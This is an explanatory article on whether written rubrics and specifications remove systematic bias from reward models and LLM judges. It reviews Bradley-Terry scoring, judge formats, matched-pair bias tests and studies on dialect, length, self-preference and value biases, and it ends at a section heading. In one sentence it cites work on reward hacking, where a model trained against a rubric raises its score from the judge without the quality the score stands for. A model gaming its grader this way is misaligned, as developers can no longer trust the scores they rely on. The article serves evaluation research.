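# Do written specifications remove systematic bias from reward models and automated graders?

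## How automated scoring works and where a written standard enters it

In automated scoring, one AI model assesses what another has written. Developers use it during training to rate many of a language model's candidate responses, and the training procedure then pushes the model towards the kind that scored well. After training, they use it to grade the finished model on tasks that have no answer key, such as essays, medical advice or open conversation. Human experts could do both jobs, and they remain the usual standard of comparison for evaluation, but they are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that its best automated grader cost less than a thousandth as much as non-expert human graders.

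Such scores can depend on things other than quality. A scorer may favour long answers or a confident tone, or rate a text in standard English above the same content in a dialect. Many developers have responded by writing down what a good answer consists of. Some write a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a scorer marks a response. Others write a longer specification, up to a full document on how a model should behave. Researchers disagree about whether such text removes the bias. Some think bias arises where a standard is vague, so a precise standard removes it. Others think it comes from features that the scorer learned in training and that no written standard can change. Still others think the text has biases of its own, which come from what its writers chose to list and how heavily they weighted it. Much of this disagreement depends on what kind of scorer is used,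 what it takes as input, and how its verdicts become a number.

### Reward models

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference data to give a response a numerical score, which they then use to train another model. Preference data consist of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which one a person (or another model) preferred. The usual way of turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. In the version that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, every item $i$ has a latent strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

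$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number at all, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that the higher-scoring response wins is 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. It depends only on this difference, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, relies on this to shift its reward model's scores so that responses written by its labellers average zero.

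Training adjusts the model's parameters until the responses that people chose tend to come out ahead. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) shows that the size of each update scales with $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing.

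The loss uses the annotators' choices but not their reasons. Suppose that annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time (an invented figure). The model that best fits these choices will score the longer answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. The calculation would be the same if the annotators had favoured true answers at the same rate.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that converts the model's final internal state into one number. The InstructGPT team did this with a 6-billion-parameter model and trained it on 33,000 prompts, with labellers ranking four to nine responses to each. The finished model takes only a prompt and a response as input and returns a number in a single pass. A conventional scalar reward model therefore has no access to a rubric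 when it scores a response, and a developer who rewrites the labelling guidelines without changing the reward model will get the same scores as before.

Some reward models, however, can take a written standard, as LLM judges do. *GRAM* (2025) contrasts scalar reward models with generative ones, in which a language model takes an instruction together with the prompt and two responses, and predicts a label for the better response. The written standard can be part of that instruction.

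### LLM judges

An LLM judge, or automated grader, is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two responses and names the better one or declares a tie. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known pairwise prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. The prompt tells the judge to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. The instructions on detail and length are in tension, because a more detailed answer is usually longer.

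In direct scoring, the judge sees a single response and returns a number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a judge rate responses from 1 to 10 and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. In one version the judge saw only the prompt and the response. In another it also saw a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, for comparison. Context easily sways direct scores made without a reference, which is the reason Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) give in *Justice or Prejudice?* for having judges compare pairs of responses in most of their tests. Dev and colleagues chose direct scoring because many evaluations have no second response to compare and need a finer scale than better or worse.

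The remaining format goes criterion by criterion. The judge answers a yes-or-no question for each item in a rubric, and a formula combines the answers. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics of 7 to 20 items per prompt. Each item carried one of four labels, which they converted into weights: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall". With $w_j$ as the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not, the weighted rubric score is

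$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between a prompt with twenty criteria and one with seven. Some rubrics also list faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a model is trained to raise the score that a judge gives it against a rubric, assigns each fault a negative weight. The response earns the absolute value of that weight when the judge finds the fault absent. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect by rephrasing each fault as a positive requirement, such as avoiding misinformation.

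A judge can also receive the whole rubric and still return one overall grade. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and the "single rubric" method of Dev and colleagues works the same way. No formula combines scores for each criterion, so nobody can tell from the grade how heavily the judge weighted each one, or whether something absent from the rubric affected it. Two studies may therefore both report that their grader used a rubric but mean different procedures.

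Splitting a rubric into finer criteria can make grading less accurate. Dev and colleagues tested graders on student essays, biology answers, records of an AI agent ordering DNA, and attempts to elicit harmful output. Their single-rubric method cut the average error against expert grades by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline graders, while breaking the rubric into weighted sub-criteria did consistently worse than simpler approaches. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for tasks where completeness is important, because a judge working through narrow checks can miss that something large is absent. These findings concern accuracy, and a more accurate format may still leave more room for unlisted impressions to affect the score.

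Criteria also differ in how much they leave to the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check against a known target from "fuzzy" ones, which require understanding language. For example, a program can check "Gives the boiling point of water as 100 °C", but "Explains the process clearly" is fuzzy, and whatever the judge has learned to associate with clarity will affect its verdict.

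### How a written standard reaches a scorer

The oldest way to bring a written standard into automated scoring is through instructions to human labellers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers gave hired labellers written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors and wrote far longer instructions, which defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", gave examples of each, and explained how to trade them off. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) reports that detailed guidance on which styles or values to prioritise is general practice.

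Guidelines of this kind can change during a project, as the InstructGPT team's did. The team also told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, including the data for the reward model, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The labellers worked from these written instructions, while the reward model was trained only on the labellers' choices, which reflected anything they had added to the guidelines or failed to apply.

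A written standard can also go in the judge's prompt, where it is present every time the judge scores. A developer can edit it and rerun the grading the same day. Experts or a model may write the criteria. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write most of their rubrics, using reference answers.

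The standard can also enter through data. A model with the specification in its prompt writes example responses, or labels which of two responses fits the specification better, and developers train a scorer on the results. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, does this with a short list of general principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such a constitution and a rubric as the same mathematical object at different levels of detail. In this account, the constitution applies to all inputs, and a rubric is the constitution conditioned on a particular input. If the trained scorer is a scalar reward model, the specification has shaped its parameters, but the text is not part of its input when it scores.

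A single system can combine these routes. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude into 329 criteria, and used the 89 that were relevant to their experiments. The model they intended to train scored candidate responses on each criterion and ranked the same responses using the constitution as guidance. The researchers then fitted weights so that the weighted sum of criterion scores predicted the rankings. The constitution therefore affects the individual scores through the wording of the criteria, and the weights through the rankings. Bias could enter at any of these steps, and correcting it at one would not necessarily correct it at the others.

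For the same reason, results from one route do not readily carry over to another. An experiment that adds a sentence to a judge's prompt provides little evidence about a reward model trained on human labellers' choices, and vice versa.

### What counts as systematic bias

Systematic bias is a consistent shift in score caused by a feature that the task's standard does not count as quality. It is group-linked when the feature goes with membership of a social group, as a dialect or a name does. The test for it is the matched pair: two versions of one response, $y_A$ and $y_B$, that differ only in the feature under test. An unbiased scorer $S$ gives both the same expected score for the prompt $x$:

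$$\mathbb{E}[S(x, y_A)] = \mathbb{E}[S(x, y_B)].$$

Ye and colleagues automated this kind of test. In most of their experiments, the judge compares two answers, a second model or a fixed rule alters one answer or the instructions, and the judge compares them again. One edit lengthens an answer without adding information, and another inserts an invented book citation. They catalogue twelve biases, including position, length and deference to authority. An edit has to change enough to reveal a bias while keeping the answer equally correct and preserving its meaning as far as possible. Every matched-pair study is vulnerable to edits that change the meaning. If rewriting an answer in another style loses a nuance, part of the drop in its score is justified.

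A matched pair of responses detects bias in the scorer, while a related check used by Gaebler and colleagues detects bias in the model that is answering. They remove a user's stated opinion or demographic details from the prompt, generate new responses, and check whether the substance changes.

The definition includes the word "expected" because a judge may give two different verdicts on the same text. Ye and colleagues therefore rerun every comparison twice, once unchanged and once with the edit. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same in the unchanged rerun, and the robustness rate is the share that stay the same after the edit. If these rates were, hypothetically, 95% and 85%, about ten points of the instability would come from the edit and five from chance. A study also needs the signed average to establish bias, because a judge that switches towards the longer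 answer as often as away from it is unreliable but not biased. A scalar reward model gives the same text the same score every time, but the average must still cover many pairs because any single pair may be unusual.

Low agreement between judges is also distinct from systematic bias. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* points out that such comparisons often have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs are similar, so even competent people will sometimes disagree. High agreement doesn't guarantee fairness either, since two judges that both mark down a dialect can agree perfectly. Average absolute error can also hide bias because it discards the direction of each error. For a particular group, a grader that is always three points too harsh has the same average absolute error as one that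 is three points off in random directions.

Whether a feature is a source of bias depends on the task. Marking down faulty grammar is correct on a grammar test, but on a chemistry question it would be bias unless the error made the chemistry wrong or unintelligible. The InstructGPT guidelines count clear language as helpful and overlong or rambling answers as unhelpful, so a labeller who marked down rambling was following the standard, while one who rewarded length for its own sake was not.

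If bias were defined relative to the rubric, a developer could add the biasing feature as a criterion and no longer have to call it a bias, though the people who lost points before would still lose them. The definition therefore refers to the standard of the task, meaning what the task is meant to measure. A rubric is an attempt to write that standard down, and it can be wrong.

### A worked example of the score gap

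In an invented example, a judge marks pupils' explanations of photosynthesis using a rubric with four criteria, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation has two versions with the same content, one in standard English and one in a dialect. The judge passes the dialect version less often on three of the four criteria.

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Shortfall in pass rate, percentage points | Effect on a score out of 100 |
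|---|---|---|---|
| Names what goes in and what comes out | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts the steps in the right order | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Explains the process clearly | 2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Suits the intended reader | 1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Whole rubric | 10 | | 5.5 |

Under the rubric, the dialect version scores 5.5 points lower on average. If the same judge instead gave one holistic grade out of 100, and took off a further 8 points for impressions the rubric doesn't list, such as a sense that the writer is less educated, the gap would be 13.5 points. Switching from the holistic grade to the rubric would remove 8 of those points and leave 5.5, about two fifths of the gap.

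In general, let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the two versions in the probability that the judge passes them on criterion $j$, expressed in percentage points, and let $u$ be the number of points that come from unlisted impressions. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \delta_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{holistic}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \delta_j}{\sum_j w_j} + u.$$

Because expected values add, this holds even when the judge's verdicts on different criteria are correlated. The rubric gap is a weighted average of the misjudgements, so it depends on the weights and cannot exceed the largest misjudgement. Reversing the weights in the example to 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises the gap from 5.5 to 12 points, even though the judge treats the dialect the same way. Replacing a fuzzy criterion with one that a program can check should bring its $\delta_j$ close to zero, provided the program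 finds the relevant content equally well in both versions.

The subtraction of 8 points assumes that the holistic judge weights the listed criteria as the rubric does, and that the unlisted impression stays out of the verdicts on the criteria. The second assumption is harder to defend, because a judge who can't express a poor impression in an overall grade may express it in the verdict on "clearly" instead. If the judge became 3 points harsher towards the dialect version on every criterion, the rubric gap would be 8.5 points and the rubric would have removed only 5 of the original 13.5. A narrow question may also leave the judge less room for error, in which case the $\delta_j$ would shrink along with $u$. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs the pass rates on each criterion for matched pairs, and holistic grades from the same judge on the same texts.

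## The case that precise standards remove bias

A grader told only to mark an essay for quality has to decide which features count and how good the essay must be to earn each mark. The grader's expectations of the writer can influence both decisions. For example, if a pupil's story has a lively plot but poor spelling, a grader who expects little of the pupil may give the spelling more weight without noticing, and so give the story a lower mark. On the view that precise standards remove bias, most bias enters through these decisions. A standard that names the criteria and describes each level makes many of them in advance, which leaves fewer for the writer's name or dialect to influence.

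In the photosynthesis example, such a standard would reduce both parts of the gap, the unlisted impressions $u$ and the misjudgement $\delta_j$ on each criterion, without changing the grader. If this view is right, the same people should show a gap when they grade on a vague scale but not when they grade on a specific one, even though their attitudes don't change.

### Quinn's experiment with teachers

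Quinn made that comparison with 1,549 American schoolteachers in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (*Educational Evaluation and Policy Analysis*, 2020). As Quinn explains in *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next), each teacher read a short account of a weekend in a child's handwriting, supposedly by a boy in second grade. In one version the boy's brother is named Dashawn, which signals a Black author, and in the other he is named Connor, which signals a white one. The versions were otherwise identical, and Quinn randomly assigned each teacher one of them.

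The teachers rated the text twice. They first placed it on a seven-level scale, from far below to far above grade level, whose levels were not defined. They then moved to a new screen, from which they could not go back, and rated the text against a four-level rubric: the writer fails to recount an event, attempts to recount one, recounts one with some detail, or gives a well-elaborated account.

On the vague scale, about 35% of teachers rated the "Connor" version at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the "Dashawn" version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. Under the rubric, about 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings. The gap on the vague scale was wider among white teachers (about 8 points) and female teachers (7 points), and widest in schools where no ethnic group had a clear majority (13 points). Quinn found no significant gap under the rubric in any of these groups,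 though he calls the subgroup analyses exploratory.

Quinn also measured the teachers' racial attitudes with a timed word-sorting test and direct questions about how warmly they felt towards each group. Neither measure predicted the size of the gap. This is consistent with the idea that the scale matters more than the attitudes of the person using it, but the evidence is weak because only 675 teachers produced valid results on the timed test and researchers dispute whether that test measures individual attitudes at all.

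In Edutopia, an education magazine, Quinn describes rubrics as a way to slow down a teacher's thinking, so that the teacher compares the work with the criteria instead of acting on a gut reaction. His results fit this explanation but also fit others, because the two ratings differed in more than precision.

Every teacher used the vague scale first and the rubric second. This order kept the rubric's criteria from influencing the ratings on the vague scale, but it also made the rubric rating each teacher's second look at the text, and a second look might reduce bias on any scale. On the other hand, people tend to stay consistent with a judgement they have just made. That tendency would have carried the gap over into the rubric rating, where no gap appeared. Quinn could have separated these effects by randomising the order.

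The number of levels changed too. A slight bias may be enough to move a rating from "at grade level" to "slightly below" but too small to move it across one of the rubric's wider steps, and Quinn says he can't rule this out. Roughly a third of ratings fell above each of the two cut-offs, so the gap did not vanish merely because nearly all the rubric ratings fell on one side.

A more serious difficulty is that the rubric covered only how well the writer recounts an event, while "grade level" also covers spelling, grammar, organisation, imagination and how the child compares with other seven-year-olds. In the notation of the photosynthesis example, Quinn measured one $\delta_j$ and found it close to zero. A school that wants a mark for writing as a whole would need more criteria, some as fuzzy as "imaginative", and teachers might still mark the Black child down on those.

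The sample also limits what the result can show. A rough calculation, assuming two equal groups and no statistical adjustment, gives each gap a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. On that estimate, the 4.7-point gap on the vague scale is barely distinguishable from zero, and the true gap under the rubric could be several points in either direction. Other research on teachers is inconclusive. ASCD's *Can Rubrics Reduce Grading Bias?* (2025), a research column for educators, cites a review of 37 studies of grading bias in which the findings vary and become less consistent as the methods become more sophisticated.

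Quinn's experiment is good evidence that a racial gap can disappear when graders answer a narrow question about the text they are grading, but weaker evidence that a rubric removes bias from an overall mark.

### Lin's exam study

The same view implies that a grader's ability should hardly matter if the standard settles what each mark requires. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this with LLM judges on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The questions covered eight subjects, from mathematics to Chinese, and called for short answers, essays or drawings that the models described in words.

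Lin used two relatively cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna, from the small tier of its family, and Claude Sonnet 5, from the middle tier of its own. Each ran at three settings of reasoning effort, which is roughly how much the model works through a problem before it answers. These six configurations each answered all 24 questions. Lin added a sheet of official answers and an empty sheet, and each configuration then graded all eight sheets, including its own, three times, for a total of 3,456 verdicts. Lin uses "rubric" for the whole scoring standard, meaning the official answer and any criteria and levels that the examiners published.

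The two added sheets provided a check on the scale. The empty sheet scored zero every time, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks on the questions that had them. Lin then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers and how much from the judges. The score that judge $j$ gives to answer $i$ can be written as

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + g_j + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how far answer $i$ stands above or below it, $g_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains, such as one judge's particular liking for one answer. For the six model-written sheets, 95.6% of the variance came from $a_i$, 0.2% from $g_j$ and 4.3% from $e_{ij}$ (the figures are rounded). Those shares use each judge's average over three gradings. For single gradings, Lin reports the intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that in this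 notation is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

It is 1 when the judges are interchangeable and 0 when the scores reflect no real difference between answers. The six judges reached 0.922.

Using more capable judges made little difference to the scores. Increasing a judge's reasoning effort changed the average score it gave by less than 0.01 of full marks, although increasing GPT-5.6 Luna's effort as a writer raised the scores it earned from 0.790 to 0.934. When Lin added the two companies' more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as judges, their scores differed from the cheap panel's average by no more than the cheap judges differed from one another.

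The 95.6% doesn't rule out a bias that all the judges share. If every judge took the same five points off answers written in a dialect, the deduction would be part of $a_i$ and would count as variance that comes from the answer. A small judge share does rule out large differences in general leniency between judges.

### Length and family preference

Lin therefore also looked for two specific biases, towards longer answers and towards a judge's own model family. Within a typical question, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score was between +0.60 and +0.74, depending on the judge, which at first seems to suggest a bias towards longer answers.

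Such a correlation can arise without any preference for length. Suppose a question asks for three causes of a flood, worth two points each. An answer that gives all three will usually be longer than one that gives a single cause, and it should score higher. The correlation among answers to the same question will therefore be strongly positive even if length itself has no effect on the judge's scores.

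To test whether the judges rewarded length itself, Lin compared answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, which averaged about 230 characters, with answers from Claude Sonnet 5, which averaged about 520. If they did, Sonnet 5 should have scored much higher, but the two models' average scores were 0.875 and 0.868. The rise from 0.790 to 0.934 with greater effort occurred entirely among Luna's short answers. At high effort, Luna's answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet 5's with fewer than half the characters.

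This is reasonable evidence against a large length bonus, though weaker than a matched pair would provide. Judges that rewarded length would also produce equal averages if Sonnet 5's answers were somewhat weaker in content. The averages also pool all the questions. If most of the extra characters were in the prose essays, where the six writers' scores hardly differed, the averages would provide little evidence about length on the other questions. Padding an answer without adding information, as Ye and colleagues do, would be a more direct test.

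Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet 5 judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864, respectively. Both scored Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher, but the gap was smaller when Sonnet 5 was judging, which is the opposite of what would happen if judges favored their own model family. Lin cautions that with only one model per family, the design cannot separate self-preference from the peculiarities of each model. Other researchers have found self-preference even under objective criteria.

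### Removing the criteria, then the official answer

In the most informative test, Lin removed parts of the scoring standard. The same six judges regraded the same eight sheets on the twelve questions with the most detailed guidance, under two conditions. In one, they saw the official answer but no criteria or levels. In the other, they saw only the question and the answer they were grading.

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability, which was 0.880 with the full standard and 0.888 with the official answer alone. Scores rose by 0.016 of full marks, and the judges diverged slightly more on each answer. Removing the official answer as well cut reliability to 0.628 and inflated scores by 0.074. Even the score for the sheet of official answers fell to 0.957, because the judges could no longer identify these as the official answers. Without the official answer, more reasoning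 effort brought a judge's scores closer to those it gave with the full standard. Effort mattered much less when the official answer was present.

Without the official answer, the writers' scores stayed as far apart as before on a mathematics question and one of the civics questions, where a judge could work out the right answer for itself. On questions that a judge could check only against the official answer, the spread between writers shrank to about a third of its earlier size. A judge without the official answer first has to answer the question itself, so its own ability begins to affect the scores.

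The reference answer thus accounted for most of the effect. Comparing a response with a known answer is close to matching, which leaves little room for the judge's impressions of the writer to affect the grade. The study therefore supports the case for precise standards where a correct answer exists. Many of the tasks for which developers write rubrics have no such answer, so the judge must rely on the criteria alone.

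Lin's experiment does not establish that criteria are useless in that situation, because it never gave judges the criteria without the official answer. Criteria for an exam question may also restate much of the official answer, in which case removing them but keeping the answer would take away little information. Three of the twelve questions had no official answer, but these were writing tasks, and the essays scored within 0.04 of one another whatever the judges saw. Either the six essays were about equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and Lin notes that only human markers could decide which. The finding that scores stayed as far apart without the criteria rests on just the five questions where the writers' scores had differed clearly in the first place.

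No human marker scored any of the answers. The empty sheet and the official answers fix the two ends of the scale, but between them the study shows only that the judges agree with one another, not that they agree with an examiner. Lin also didn't test any group-linked feature. All the graded answers came from two AI models or the examination board, with no pupils' names and no comparison of dialects or of first- and second-language writers, so the study can't show whether an official answer would have closed a gap like Quinn's.

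### Anti-bias instructions in 2023

Some earlier experiments on decisions about people varied group-linked features and then added a sentence or two to the model's prompt. The added text specified what the model should ignore but did not define a good decision. These experiments belong to this side of the debate because they suggested that plain written instructions could change how a model uses a demographic feature.

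*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested how Anthropic's Claude 2.0 answered yes-or-no questions in 70 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. Each question described a person, and "yes" was always the favourable outcome. The researchers varied only the person's age, race and gender, which gave 9,450 questions, and compared the log-odds of "yes" with those for a 60-year-old white man. Without added instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and gender were smaller when the questions indicated them only through a name.

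The most effective additions were a statement that discrimination was illegal and an instruction to decide as though the protected characteristics had been removed from the profile. Each lowered the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which corresponds to raising a person's chance of a "yes" from 50% to about 54%. A model can also eliminate discrimination by giving everybody the same answer, so the researchers compared its decisions with and without the additions. The correlation was about 0.92, so the additions left most of the original judgements in place.

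These results depended on the wording and the setting. The discrimination score varied about as much across question styles, such as an emotional plea and a formal list of facts, as across anti-bias instructions. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that real decisions may involve longer documents. Karvonen and Marks later found that such instructions fail once a hiring prompt contains realistic detail (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025).

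Karvonen and Marks cite a second 2023 study, *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, as evidence that prompting was enough to remove race and gender bias in simple tests, but Veldanda, Grob and colleagues found no significant race or gender gap to remove. They gave GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Claude real résumés with invented names and asked whether each was suitable for a job category. They did find gaps for pregnancy, maternity leave and political affiliation, which were largest in Claude.

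In an appendix, they repeated the test for Bard and Claude with an Equal Opportunity Employer statement in the prompt. Each cell below gives the percentage-point difference in Claude's acceptance rate between the two kinds of résumé, first without the statement and then with it.

| Résumés compared | IT | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without a mention of pregnancy | 31 → 3 | 39 → 13 | 33 → 14 |
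| With and without a maternity leave gap | 18 → 9 | 24 → 26 | 20 → 32 |
| Democratic and Republican supporters | 22 → 42 | 16 → 20 | 14 → 16 |

The statement cut the pregnancy gap in all three job categories. It had mixed effects on the maternity gap, and the political gap widened in every category. One possible reason is that US federal law forbids hiring discrimination over pregnancy, while only some jurisdictions forbid it over political affiliation, so a statement about equal opportunity may not have covered political affiliation.

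## The case that bias sits in what the scorer has learned

A rubric can tell a scorer to check whether an explanation is clear, but the scorer learned what clear writing looks like in training. If most of the clear explanations in the training text were in standard English, the scorer may have learned to treat standard English as a sign of clarity. It would then apply that association to the criterion "Explains the process clearly" as readily as to an instruction to rate the whole answer. On this view, a written standard only selects among associations the scorer has already learned.

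In the photosynthesis example, a rubric would remove the unlisted impressions $u$ but leave each $\delta_j$ unchanged. Adding criteria would not help unless a program could check them, because the judge would apply the new criteria with the same associations.

If bias sits in what the scorer has learned, scorers should keep preferences from their early training even after developers train them on human choices. Developers should also be able to find the bias inside the model and change the scores by changing it there. Researchers have found evidence of both, though neither finding settles whether a written standard can suppress the bias.

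### Reading a reward model's preferences word by word

Developers build reward models from language models that have already learned a great deal about which words go together. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that earlier learning is still detectable in the finished reward model. Its method, exhaustive token search, uses a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary (every word or word fragment it can read) as a reply, so the search is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer.

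An earlier study by largely the same team examined two reward models that one developer had built with the same preference data. The highest scores went to variants of "Love" in the model based on Google's Gemma and to variants of "Freedom" in the one based on Meta's Llama.

In the 2026 study, researchers tested ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers compared the models' scores for words from a psychologists' dictionary of two broad dimensions of value: agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

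Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the models were ranking values and not simply favouring certain words. The averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d*). The difference was one of emphasis, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

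A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. For "best", Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed for "worst". For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher for "best" also ranked them higher for "worst", so those differences may reflect the words themselves more than values.

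Christian and colleagues then looked for the split in the language models themselves, by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the same words. They found it both in the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests, and in the pretrained versions that came before. To compare two models over the whole vocabulary, they gave each token the score

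$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability for the token and $q$ is Llama's. The difference in logs is positive when Llama favours the token, and the weight in front keeps out junk that neither model would ever write. With invented figures, a word with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$ scores 0.48. A fragment with $p = 10^{-12}$ and $q = 10^{-8}$ has a much larger difference in logs, 9.2 against 1.6, but its score is practically zero. The researchers compared 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on the "greatest thing ever" question. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21, and the gap tended to widen as the models got larger.

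### Training from different base models on the same data

The ten public reward models differed in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, trained both with the same settings and preference data, and repeated the token search after every 1,000 training steps.

When the two models were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. As expected, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families", but the gap did not close.

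The amount of data mattered more than its source. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, about 100,000 were needed to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. A large developer can collect that many. The InstructGPT team collected rankings of at least four responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which imply nearly 200,000 pairs. However, about 100,000 pairs did not close the gap when the researchers added a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences as well.

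This is good evidence that a model already has preferences when preference training begins, but weaker evidence that the training cannot remove a given bias. Few pairs in an ordinary dataset bear on whether freedom is better than love, so the model's starting preferences on such questions are likely to remain. Nobody in this experiment wrote a standard that addressed agency and communion, or labelled data to fit one. A developer who did so might need far fewer than 100,000 pairs.

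The question of what is the greatest thing ever also has no correct answer, so the experiment shows that two scorers disagree but not which of them is biased. One-word answers are very different from the responses that reward models usually score.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, provides some evidence from full responses. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked text from their own base model, or a close relative of it, higher than other reward models did. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it held regardless of the data used to train the reward models.

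Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning more directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, although they studied models that make decisions, not models that score. They finetuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three runs per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data.

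The later training still had large effects. On a test of whether believable conclusions distort judgements of valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After their original instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves latent tendencies that later training brings out. If so, a scorer may show a bias that nobody could have measured in its base model, and choosing a base model with low measured bias would offer limited protection.

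### A direction inside the judge

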